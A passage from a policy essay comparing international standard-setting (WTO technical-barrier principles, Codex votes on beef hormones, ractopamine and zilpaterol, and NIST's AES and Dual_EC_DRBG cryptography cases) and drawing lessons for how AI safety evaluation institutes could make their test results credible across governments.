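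*Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, objected that the WTO itself would fail this test of openness, since its members decide who may join. It also noted, correctly, that the WTO now asks more of a voluntary standard than of a treaty, which needs only the consent of the states that sign it. There is a fairly good reason for this, because a treaty binds the states that agreed to it, while Article 2.4 can turn a standard into a constraint on governments that had no part in writing it.

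Both cases bear on the argument that power decides which international rules governments accept. Peru is a far smaller market than the EU, yet it won by citing a text from a UN food body, which counts against the simplest form of that argument. But the United States used openness in the tuna case to escape a standard it did not want, and it has raised similar objections in the TBT Committee. According to Wijkström and McDaniels, it dismissed the International Olive Council's grading standard as the work of European and Mediterranean countries. It also defended stricter packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft partly by arguing that the UN's civil aviation agency decides by vote. A government that dislikes a standard will look for flaws in the procedure, and a standards body can reduce their number by following its procedure carefully.

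The principles have also become harder to enforce legally. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to stall the ruling by appealing it.

### The American and European views of what counts

The United States and the European Union both support international standards, but they disagree about which bodies can produce them. On the American view, a standard is international if its developer follows the six principles, so a private American organisation could produce one. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM International, an American standards developer, argued that the 2000 decision makes the process critical and the body's name irrelevant. The EU prefers a short list of established bodies: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its trade agreement with South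 Korea names these three as the relevant bodies for the safety of electronic products.

Governments argued over whether to name specific standards bodies during the Doha Round, the trade negotiations that began in 2001. Supporters said that competing bodies produce duplicate and contradictory requirements, which split markets, raise costs and make it easier for protectionist industries to capture a regulator. They argued that if governments concentrated the work in a few bodies, companies and officials everywhere would know where to participate, and the standards would improve.

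Their opponents replied that relevance has to be judged for each standard. If governments named a body, they would be endorsing all its future standards unread, including any that reflected the interests of only a few members. The opponents also doubted that a handful of organisations could cover every product, and thought competition would produce better standards.

Both arguments are reasonable, and each suits the side that makes it. ISO and IEC fit the way European countries organise standard-setting, as Büthe and Mattli's survey suggested, while the United States wants the work of its many competing bodies to count. Some negotiators saw the six principles as a possible compromise, but the talks wound down without agreement.

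Some governments have committed to the six principles in their own trade agreements. McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 regional trade agreements in force at the end of 2017. Of these, 200 had provisions on technical barriers to trade, and 55 of the 200 included such a commitment. The EU and Chile signed the first of the 55 in 2002.

| Party | Agreements that adopt the six principles | Share of its agreements with provisions on technical barriers |
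|---|---|---|
| Chile | 13 | 62% |
| United States | 10 | 83% |
| South Korea | 10 | 62% |
| Peru | 10 | 77% |
| Singapore | 6 | 30% |
| European Union | 3 | 10% |

Only about 5% of the 200 agreements name particular bodies, some for all products and others for a single sector. One of them, between Switzerland and China, lists ISO, IEC, ITU and Codex.

In 41 of the 55 agreements, the parties must use the principles to determine whether an international standard exists. The principles began as advice to standards bodies, but these agreements make them a binding test that governments apply to the bodies' work. None of the agreements explains how to apply the test, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same standard. The count shows what governments signed, but not whether any regulator later rejected a standard because the process for developing it was closed.

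Under the European approach, an AI testing guide from a new group of institutes would carry little weight until an established body adopted it, while under the American approach it could count on its own merits if the group's process met the six principles. The TBT Agreement does not list recognized standards bodies, and the Appellate Body read this as a sign that the agreement encourages new bodies to write standards.

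### Would the Network pass?

The Network has published a guide to best practice, though it does not claim to be a standards body. The AI Security Institute describes the Network's purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring and evaluating advanced AI. A government could base its testing rules for AI products on the guide and tell the WTO that it was following an international standard.

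A challenger could first question whether the Network is a standards body. One guide might be enough to qualify it, and standards need not be its main work. Whether its standards work is recognized is more doubtful, because its members represent 35 countries, counting all 27 in the EU, or roughly a fifth of the WTO's membership. The table below assumes the Network qualifies and compares it with each principle.

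| Principle | What public documents show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The members have published common practices and a list of open questions. It is unclear whether outsiders could comment on drafts. | Meets in part |
| Openness | Membership has not changed since the launch in 2024, and there is no sign of a rule that lets any WTO member join on request. | Fails as things stand |
| Impartiality and consensus | The members look for consensus, and companies and civil society groups attend some meetings. It is unclear how members settle disagreements or what weight outsiders' views carry. | Unclear |
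| Effectiveness and relevance | The guidance fits test settings to the purpose of the test and leaves safety limits to governments. It is unclear how often members will review it. | Largely meets |
| Coherence | The members coordinate with one another. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, and it is unclear how the Network divides the work with it. | Unclear |
| Development dimension | The founding text lists inclusion as an area of work, but Kenya is the only African member and Latin America has none. | States the aim, fails so far on participation |

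Openness is the most serious problem. A government that relied on the guide would have to show that admission to the Network is more or less automatic, which Mexico failed to show for the AIDCP. Kenya's membership is some evidence of openness, since Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement from which the Network grew. But it is unclear whether Kenya applied or the members invited it, and invitation at the members' discretion was the problem with the AIDCP. India is still outside the Network. It may never have asked to join, but Mexico lost when it made the same point about countries outside the AIDCP.

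The existing guide would not meet the WTO's openness principle even if the Network changed its membership rules now, because a body has to be open at every stage of a standard's development and the Network's ten members wrote the guide among themselves. A later edition could meet the principle if other countries were free to join before work on it began.

Impartiality is harder to judge from outside. NIST reported that the preliminary consensus at the Network's meeting in San Diego reflected many of the efforts of its own institute, CAISI, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that CAISI had recently released for public comment. Outsiders could object to the draft, but they had to send their objections to an American agency. CAISI's influence may simply be what happens when an experienced institute arrives with a decent draft. It may also be an attempt to gain an advantage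 by shaping the first draft, which is a familiar tactic in standard-setting. An official in Delhi or Brasília who sees American practice become common practice has no good way to tell which explanation is right.

The obvious fix would be to publish a rule that admits the relevant body of any WTO member on request, and to open drafts to comment for at least 60 days. But Wijkström and McDaniels wonder whether full openness, in the WTO's consensus-driven sense, would dilute the technical content of standards, slow the work down and drive participants into private or regional groups. They suggest concentrating on sound science and good procedure, because a government finds it hard to dismiss a standard that has both. The worry about speed seems especially strong for AI, where a method can go out of date in months.

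The Network could also stay small and hand its texts to a body that is already open. Adobe developed the PDF format on its own, and in 2005 ISO adopted a version of it as a standard for long-term storage. A Network guide could take the same route, as long as ISO reopened the text for its own members to debate. ISO could not simply delegate the drafting to the Network and approve the result, because under the 2000 decision the six principles also apply to work that a standards body delegates.

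### Test reports and AI services

Even a perfect score on all six principles would not oblige any government to believe a test result. The TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". A guide to testing how much a model helps with chemistry could fit that definition. A report that one version of one model gave dangerous answers in October does not, and neither Article 2.4 nor the 2000 decision covers it. (The Agreement has separate rules on accepting foreign test results.)

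The principles can still indirectly make a report more credible. If an institute uses a method that many countries helped to write, foreign officials have less reason to suspect that it designed the test to embarrass a rival's model. But a fair process for writing the method doesn't show whether the staff ran the test properly or whether a minister held back other results, so officials would still have to ask about both.

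The TBT Agreement's reach into AI is also unsettled. A note in the Agreement limits its scope to products and the processes and methods for making them, although ISO and IEC's guide also covers services. A separate WTO treaty covers services. An AI model inside a car or a surgical robot is part of a product, so the Agreement should apply to regulations on it. A chatbot that runs on a server in another country looks more like a service. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because users can run them on their own machines. A government could therefore have a duty to consider an international testing standard when it regulates a model in a robot, but not when it regulates the same model in a web browser.

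## Keeping scientific findings apart from political choices

Even with a fair procedure for writing standards, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission, scientists estimate the risk from a substance in food, and governments then decide on a limit. This usually causes little trouble. At one meeting in July 2012, the Commission adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues, according to the American delegation's account, USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). At the same meeting, it split almost evenly over a drug that makes pigs leaner. Drugs that make farm animals grow faster have divided the Commission since 1995, and in the latest case many governments accepted the science but still voted against the limit.

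### How Codex sets a limit

The scientists sit on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which also assesses veterinary drugs. Two UN agencies convene the committee, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its members serve as independent experts rather than as delegates of their countries.

For a drug, JECFA looks for the highest dose that causes no effect in animals or people and divides it by a safety factor, commonly 100 when the evidence comes from animals. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. JECFA then uses residue measurements from treated animals and data on diets to recommend a maximum residue limit for each tissue.

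Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's principles, this work is risk assessment, and deciding what to do about the risk is risk management. Governments manage the risk through an eight-step procedure. The Commission approves work on a new standard at Step 1. At Steps 2 and 3, its secretariat prepares a draft and sends it to governments for comment. For a veterinary drug, the draft comes from JECFA's recommendations. A committee of governments discusses the draft at Step 4, and the Commission adopts it provisionally at Step 5. Governments comment again at Step 6, and the committee discusses the draft again at Step 7. The Commission adopts the final standard at Step 8.

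Members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission must make every effort to reach consensus before they vote. If they do vote, a simple majority can adopt a limit, but changing the procedure itself requires two-thirds, as the chair explained in *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022).

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission also adopted four principles, the *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, on how much factors other than science should count. The first requires standards to rest on sound scientific analysis. The second lets members consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade, and the third mentions food labels as a way to serve both. Under the fourth, members who agree on the necessary level of health protection but disagree on other matters may abstain from accepting a standard without necessarily stopping the others from adopting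 it. The European Community's members tried to have the fourth principle deleted but did not succeed.

The criteria attached to the principles severely restrict the second one. Only factors that countries can accept worldwide should count, and they should not affect the scientific basis of the assessment. This excludes most of what governments disagree about, because they would rarely need to vote on a concern they all shared.

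### Why the votes mattered more after 1995

Codex limits are not directly binding, as a British minister told Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard, 1995). But the WTO's food safety agreement, which names Codex, had taken effect that January. Like the TBT Agreement, it favours national rules that follow the international standard, and a government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. A WTO representative told the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1997 that governments might have to justify stricter measures if another country challenged them.

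This meant that a residue limit could become evidence against a country's ban in a trade dispute, however that country had voted. Before 1995, a country that disliked a limit could decline to accept it. The fourth principle offers little protection, because the WTO agreement refers to Codex standards in general, not only to those a government has accepted.

### Hormones in beef

European countries had banned hormonal growth promoters since 1988. In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for five growth hormones, and European governments asked it to wait for a scientific conference later that year. Their motion to adjourn failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, according to its report of the session. The European Community's observer objected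 to the secrecy and warned that the Community might reconsider its participation in Codex. Several member states, including the Netherlands and Sweden, dissociated themselves from the warning.

At the same session the Europeans won a delay on bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that raises milk production, by 33 votes to 31. Some countries switched sides between the two votes. Britain, Iraq and Kenya voted to postpone the beef hormones but not BST, and Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea did the reverse. The BST limits stayed at Step 8. Twenty years later, after a third JECFA assessment, the Commission again declined to adopt them, as reported in DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

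The United States and Canada challenged the European beef ban at the WTO in 1996, in EC–Hormones. The first panel held that national measures had to conform to Codex standards where these existed. In 1998 the Appellate Body reversed that part of the ruling. It held that a government may choose more protection than Codex offers, even zero residues, provided that a risk assessment reasonably supports the measure. Europe could not point to such an assessment, because the studies it cited either found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly or discussed hormones in general without examining residues in meat.

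The judges also refused to draw a firm line between risk assessment and risk management, because the treaty mentions only assessment. They accepted that a government could consider the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, but Europe had not properly assessed that danger either. Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year, and the two sides did not settle until 2009.

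After the ruling, a ban based on consumers' distaste for hormones would probably fail at the WTO, while a ban supported by a risk assessment might survive. This gave governments whose real objections were ethical or commercial a good reason to look for scientific doubts.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat. The American regulator approved it for pigs in 1999. In 2004, JECFA set an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person, and it confirmed the figure in 2006. In 2010, it examined new Chinese data and estimated that people would take in about half the acceptable amount.

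The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The muscle limit was stricter than American law, which allowed 50 in pork and 30 in beef, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

The European Union opposed the ractopamine limits from the start, but its reasons changed. In 2007 its delegation told the committee on veterinary drugs that it could not support them because European law did not allow such drugs for growth promotion. That law dated from 1996, before the United States approved ractopamine. After the 2007 meeting, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed JECFA's work and found the data too weak to support a limit, and by 2010 the delegation was also citing unanswered safety questions. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had not assessed the original data and that studies in monkeys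 supported the human study behind the acceptable intake. This account comes from the American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), a US government paper written to make the Europeans look bad, though it quotes the official reports of the meetings.

China's objection concerned pigs' lungs and other organs, which Chinese consumers eat but JECFA had not originally considered. Chinese experiments had found residues in them. JECFA answered that people generally eat lung in place of other meat, so even higher residues in lung did not suggest a health problem. At the 2011 session (report reproduced by University of Reading, 2011), China said it could consider the limits once the relevant assessment was complete. It added that China and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork, and that a standard without their support would damage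 Codex's credibility.

The Americans considered the science settled. They told the session that no government would have to permit ractopamine on its own farms, and that the limits would let importing countries buy the meat with confidence.

Members first tried mediation through a group of eleven that included the main opponents. The group met several times before the 2011 session but failed to agree, and the EU complained that the process had not always been neutral. Members then voted 68 to 59, with 9 abstentions, against holding a vote on the limits. The limits stayed at Step 8, where they had been since 2008 according to Food Safety News, or since 2010 according to the American delegation.

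On 5 July 2012, Ghana asked the UN food safety body to vote on limits for a veterinary growth-promoting drug. Members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret and by 68 to 64 to go ahead. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so the result would have been a tie if one supporter had changed sides. There were seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

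Governments evidently drew opposite conclusions from the same standard about whether to open their markets. The EU kept its ban. In October its governments declared in Council of the EU conclusions (2012) that adoption by a slim majority undermined the standard's credibility. They cited scientific uncertainty as well as concerns about animal health and welfare. Taiwan published plans to allow residues in beef. *Codex Votes and WTO Law* (2012), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, noted that Russia was preparing to ban such residues for the first time.

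### Zilpaterol

By then a dispute had begun over zilpaterol, another drug for fattening cattle. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even putting it on the list of substances for JECFA to assess. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money, because the EU would block the limits whatever JECFA found. The Americans replied that nobody should judge a substance before scientists had examined it. The Codex Commission added zilpaterol to the list after its legal adviser pointed out that substances meeting the criteria had always been included.

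Ten years later, members had largely stopped arguing about JECFA's risk assessment. In November 2022 the American chair of the veterinary drugs committee reported consensus on it, according to the University of Reading (2022). The Commission advanced the limits to Step 5 with 87 votes in favour. Supporters then tried to skip to the final step, which needed a two-thirds majority. Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China* put the requirement at 87 votes, the same number that had backed the limits. The attempt failed with 84 votes.

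At the next session the chair, Steve Wearne of Britain, asked members first about JECFA's assessment, then about the options for managing the risk, and last about how to reach a decision. Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist, reports that members almost unanimously found the assessment sound. But Thailand and some others objected that it covered too few of the organs their people eat.

Delegates agreed on the science but not on the limits. Britain proposed a footnote under which countries would trade the meat only by mutual agreement, but other delegates feared it would create "second class standards". The Commission voted 86 to 51 to move to Step 8, and then 88 to 49 to adopt the limits, with 11 abstentions each time. China called this "the second time we witnessed the failure of Codex", and the EU said it would not accept the meat, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards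 on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). The Commission also paused work on guidance for applying the "other legitimate factors", so its members still had no agreed way of using the phrase nearly three decades after adopting it.

### Corrupted science or a dispute over values

After the 2012 vote, each side accused the other of letting politics into a scientific body. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, complained that "trade concerns are trumping science". The US agriculture secretary said in USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack* (2012) that the vote affirmed the "pre-eminent role of science".

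Some evidence supports the charge of corruption, mainly against the EU. The EU raised its legal objection before its scientific one, and its attempt to keep JECFA from evaluating zilpaterol is hard to defend as concern for evidence. But this shows that politics surrounded the scientists, not that it influenced their work. JECFA repeatedly reached the same conclusion on ractopamine while large members pressed it to reconsider. EFSA's criticism may have been politically convenient for the EU, but it could still have been right.

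Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, put more emphasis on countries' disagreement over whether the drug was politically acceptable. They expected this disagreement, and the politicisation of the science, to weaken the standard's legitimacy. They also asked whether a standard adopted by a narrow vote could carry as much weight as one adopted by consensus, although the two are legally equal under the WTO's sardines ruling. On this view, more toxicology would not have ended the dispute, because an estimate of the risk to people who eat pork does not settle whether it is acceptable to give pigs a drug only to make them leaner.

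Zilpaterol is a fairly good test of that argument, since it removed most of the scientific disagreement and left the rest.

| Limits | Votes for, against and abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour | Dispute about the science | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones, 1995 | 33, 29, 7 | 53% | European governments wanted to wait for a conference | Kept its ban and lost at the WTO |
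| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69, 67, 7 | 51% | EFSA found JECFA's data too weak | Kept its ban |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88, 49, 11 | 64% | Almost none about JECFA's conclusions | Refused to accept the meat |

Opposition shrank in 2023, but 49 votes still went against limits that almost everyone considered safe. If the dispute had been about evidence, opposition should have disappeared, so the remaining votes support the view that values or interests divided the members.

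The table gives less support to the idea that the ractopamine standard lost authority because the vote was close. The zilpaterol limits passed comfortably, and the EU still rejected them. China objected to holding a vote at all. The close result in 2012 did give opponents a good argument. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) argued that "for standards to be universally applicable, they also need to be universally accepted". But opponents would probably have kept their bans even if they had lost by a wider margin.

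This evidence also supports the sceptics who think power decides. The United States asked for a secret ballot in 1995 but a roll call in 2011, while the Europeans complained about secrecy in 1995 and requested it in 2012. Both sides seem to have chosen their procedural principles according to how they expected the vote to go. After losing, the largest markets carried on as before, much as Drezner's account of great-power disagreement would predict.

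Power is a weaker explanation for why governments that voted against the zilpaterol limits accepted JECFA's assessment. They gave up little by accepting it, because they could still vote no. Better evidence that governments rely on another body's science comes from developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol on their own farms but wanted a Codex limit so that they could check imported meat and protect their consumers. A consensus rule would have denied them that limit for as long as the EU objected, as happened with BST.

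### Measuring a danger and leaving the limit to governments

An AI evaluation institute can copy the useful part of this arrangement by measuring how often a model completes a dangerous task and leaving governments to decide what rate is too high. For example, if a model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 30 of 200 attempts, the institute reports a success rate of 15%, with a range of about 11% to 21% to allow for chance.

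A government with badly protected hospitals might reject anything above 5%. Another, whose hospitals have good defences and whose software companies want the model for security work, might accept 30%. Both can use the finding. If the institute had reported only that the model was "unsafe", the second government would have had to reject the report to keep its policy, and would probably have started looking for flaws in the test.

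It could also help to follow Wearne's order of questions and ask governments whether they accept a measurement before asking what they will do about it. A government that expects to resist a restriction would then have less need to dispute the data. The zilpaterol record suggests that this can work but does not prove it, because the drug and the state of the evidence had changed since 2012, as well as the chair's approach.

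Two differences make the AI case harder. First, JECFA's members come from many countries and serve two UN agencies, while an AI evaluation institute usually belongs to one of the governments with a stake in the result, and separating measurement from policy does not change that. Second, JECFA assesses residues on the assumption that farmers use a drug as recommended, and leaves misuse to national inspectors. An AI institute often cannot make the same assumption, because misuse is what it is trying to measure. It has to decide how skilled, patient and well equipped a hypothetical attacker would be.

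### Where the measurement already contains a choice

The neat division between scientific findings and political choices had critics inside Codex. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998), written during the BST dispute, argues that experts make value judgements throughout a risk assessment, including when they decide which risks to include, how deeply to study each one, how to weigh conflicting studies and whom to protect first. The paper quotes a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which described such a choice as "a mixture of fact, experience (often called intuition), and personal values". It also points out that JECFA already engages in risk management when it recommends a limit, because a limit implies a view about how much protection is enough. Consumers International had long opposed BST and wanted the decision delayed,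 but its general argument about value judgements does not depend on that position.

The first political choice in AI safety evaluation is which harms to test. An institute that tests whether models help with chemical weapons, but not whether they help track dissidents, reveals something about its priorities even if every score is correct. The same is true of CAISI's decision to measure how far models repeat Chinese government narratives. The EU recognized the importance of choosing what to test when it tried to keep zilpaterol off JECFA's list of substances to evaluate.

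Even after an evaluation body has chosen which harm to test for, its choice of tasks can introduce bias that nobody intended. JECFA's standard set of tissues for assessing veterinary drug residues suited people who eat muscle, liver, kidney and fat better than people who eat lungs. An English-language test of cyberattacks on American software has a similar bias.

Scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of tasks. If a model succeeds in 15% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An institute could report either figure from the same transcripts. The 15% figure suits a danger where a failed attempt exposes the attacker, and the 80% figure suits one where the attacker can keep trying. Partial credit raises the same difficulty, because a model that finishes nine of ten steps has either failed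 or done nearly all the work, depending on whether a human can easily supply the last step.

Combining scores requires a further judgement. Suppose model A succeeds at 40% of cyber tasks and 10% of chemistry tasks, while model B succeeds at 20% and 25%.

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of task count equally | 25% | 22.5% | A |
| Chemistry counts double | 20% | 23.3% | B |

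If one of A and B is Chinese and the other is American, the choice of weights becomes a diplomatic question. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they depend on how much worse a chemical attack is than a cyberattack.

Deciding how to report an uncertain result is also a political choice. If a government sets its limit at 20%, the hospital result, with its range of 11% to 21%, is probably below the limit but might not be. An institute that reports "below the limit" has decided that the public should bear the risk that the true figure is above it, while one that reports "not shown to be below the limit" has put the burden of proof on the developer.

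Consumers International wanted experts to make such judgements explicit, so that national authorities could tell the science in an assessment from the values. An AI institute would do this by publishing separate scores for each kind of task, stating what counted as a success and why, and giving results under more than one scoring rule where the difference matters. A ministry could then apply its own weights. It would also help to settle the tasks and rules before anyone has seen the scores, while governments do not yet know whose models will score badly.

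Making these choices explicit helps only up to a point, because explicit choices are easier to attack, and governments will attack them harder when more depends on the result. If a law or trade agreement were to bar models that scored above 20%, officials who had never cared about the rules for partial credit would start to argue over them.

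## Open scrutiny and what evaluators must keep secret

Foreign officials can judge a test's tasks and scoring rules only if the institute discloses them. Cryptography offers an unusually good comparison of open and closed procedures because the same agency used both. NIST, which now houses CAISI, chose an encryption standard in public between 1997 and 2000, and most of the world adopted it. A few years later, NIST approved a random number generator largely because an intelligence agency vouched for it, which damaged American credibility for well over a decade.

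### The contest for an encryption standard

By the 1990s, computers were becoming fast enough to guess the keys of NIST's existing cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. In 1993 the US government announced a secret cipher called SKIPJACK, which some officials may have seen as the successor. It came in a chip with key escrow, which let investigators with a court order recover the keys. Many manufacturers feared that nobody abroad would buy it. Smid (2021) concludes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that a cipher the government designed, evaluated and proposed by itself would struggle to win acceptance. NIST next held an open contest for a new cipher, which Smid led.

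NIST announced its plan for the Advanced Encryption Standard in January 1997, then took public comments and held an open workshop before it set the selection criteria that September. As Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) describe in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, NIST ranked security above speed, memory use and simplicity. It also wanted a cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. Companies and academics from twelve countries submitted the fifteen designs that NIST accepted. Anyone could then try to break them, including the designers of rival entries, who had a strong incentive to find flaws. NIST held one of its three conferences on the candidates in Rome. In the second round, which covered five finalists, it received 136 sets of comments and posted them all online.

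NIST kept the final decision. Its staff considered giving each cipher a numerical score, but people disagreed about how to weigh the criteria, and the staff worried that a formula adopted without much public discussion would look unfair. They instead made an overall judgement and published their reasons at length. Although American companies had led three of the five finalist teams, in October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, the work of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

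NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001, after another 90 days of public comment on the draft. ISO and IEC have adopted AES, and it now protects web traffic, phones and wireless networks nearly everywhere. The main exception is China, which requires its own ciphers in many official systems. Berson (2020), a cryptologist, has drawn lessons from the contest for building international components of nuclear communications systems.

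AES was fast, free and required for American agencies, so it would probably have spread to some extent however NIST had picked it. But SKIPJACK, whose design was secret, had the same government behind it and found few buyers. Key escrow also gave buyers a reason to refuse SKIPJACK, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the constants nobody checked

Encryption also needs random numbers, so that nobody can predict the secret keys. From 2003, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) worked together on standards for generating these numbers. The NSA, which protects American government communications and intercepts those of other countries, supplied a method called Dual_EC_DRBG.

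*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The committee, a group of outside advisers, consulted seven experts, including one from Belgium. Another, Edward Felten of Princeton University, set out the warnings NIST had received.

- In 2005, researchers noticed that whoever chose two constants in the method could secretly keep the means to predict its output. The NSA had supplied the constants.
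- In 2006, researchers showed that the output failed statistical tests for randomness. NIST kept the method at the NSA's urging and published its standard that year.
- In 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier raised the danger in *Wired* magazine. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method.

NIST had some grounds for trusting the NSA. In the 1970s the Data Encryption Standard had acquired unexplained changes to its internal tables, and outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened it. Years later, they concluded that the changes protected the cipher against an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. (The NSA had also argued for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher.)

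In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and later removed the method from its standard.

Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had built in a trapdoor, but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Felten argued that NIST would have been wrong to keep the method even if the NSA had been innocent, because the appearance of a trapdoor was enough to discourage people from adopting the standard. NIST could easily have removed the doubt by choosing new constants at random in a public "ceremony".

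Someone at NIST told the reviewers that the agency should have asked whether to accept a method that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether there was one. A foreign ministry reading an AI evaluation could likewise ask whether the institute's procedure would have let it manipulate the results unnoticed. Officials can often find that out, even though they can rarely tell whether the institute actually did so.

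Outsiders found the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG by analysing its specification. But they could not check where its two constants came from, and the NSA stood to gain from that step. An AI institute could likewise publish hundreds of pages and still leave out the one choice that a suspicious reader needs to see.

Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, described how the agency had handled the standard in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. NIST lacked expertise in the relevant mathematics and relied on the NSA's. The drafting committee ignored or played down outside comments, and NIST's records were so disorganised that staff had trouble reconstructing events. The standard named its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. NIST promised to list such co-authors openly, respond to every comment in public and put NSA designs through public review. Kelsey thought these rules would mostly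 not be enough unless the agency also gained more independent expertise and changed its culture.

NIST kept working with the NSA because federal law directs it to consult the agency. The visiting committee recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and that NIST seek changes to the consultation requirement if the requirement interfered with this.

### The cost at ISO

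ISO adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in November 2005, before NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. So a poor procedure did not prevent international acceptance at first, but it hurt the NSA later, when the agency wanted approval for something else.

In 2014 the American delegation proposed two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. Academics had found weaknesses in reduced versions, but nobody had broken the full ciphers. *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters investigation carried by iTnews, reported on the closed meetings that followed. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate wrote that all seven of his country's experts were "very concerned". Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, said trust in US government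 participants was "now non-existent".

The NSA stated in writing that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit the ciphers. This could not prove that the ciphers were secure, because a dishonest agency would have written the same thing. Delegates wanted to see the designers' reasoning, including which attacks they had tried and how much margin for error they had left. In 2017 the delegates received a 22-page explanation, but critics complained that its security analysis mostly repeated outsiders' published work.

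After a meeting in October 2016, the proposal fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Americans then dropped the weakest versions, and the rest advanced by a single vote, with Japan, Germany and Israel opposed. In April 2018 the ISO committee cancelled the project.

This fits poorly with the view that power decides which standards governments accept. Three close American partners opposed the ciphers, while Russia had been one of two countries to support them in the first consultation. However, the opponents gave up little by saying no. Similar ciphers already existed, and a retired head of the NSA's defensive division questioned whether anyone needed new ones. The delegates were also mostly technical experts, who may judge an American proposal differently than their foreign ministries would. The distrust also didn't extend to all of ISO's work, since ISO published standards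 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency tags in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

### The post-quantum contest

NIST used another open contest to find encryption methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. It called for entries in 2016, received 82, and let outsiders attack the candidates over several rounds. In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke two candidates that had survived for years. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. Researchers working mostly in Europe had designed the main encryption method, and British and German authorities recommend it. The German authority also recommends two methods that NIST did not choose.

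Chinese researchers took part in NIST's open procedure, and an entry from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached the second round, but the openness did not persuade China to rely on the result. A Chinese cryptographic association held a national contest, and in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute opened its own worldwide call for new algorithms.

Governments may want domestic standards to build up their own industry and expertise, not only because they distrust America. South Korea, an American ally, also ran a national contest and chose four algorithms in January 2025. If governments mainly want to build up industry and expertise, greater openness in Washington would not change their minds.

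### Why an AI test cannot be as open as a cipher

A good cipher remains secure when everyone knows how it works, because the only secret is the user's key. NIST could therefore publish all the candidates without weakening the winner. But an AI test can lose its value once its questions are public, since developers may train on them, deliberately or accidentally, when they collect text from the web. Questions and answers about chemical weapons or cyberattacks can also teach people how to carry out such attacks.

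Test questions are especially hard to keep secret from the developer, because testing a closed model often requires an institute to send its questions to the developer's own computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluation must protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, and finds current methods especially weak at protecting the tests. An institute could therefore withhold its questions from every foreign government and still reveal them to the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing them.

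Secrecy can also hide poor work. When an institute relies on private benchmarks, as CAISI did for part of its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, foreign readers cannot tell whether the questions were sound, badly written or chosen to make the model look weak.

### What the Network and Canada recommend

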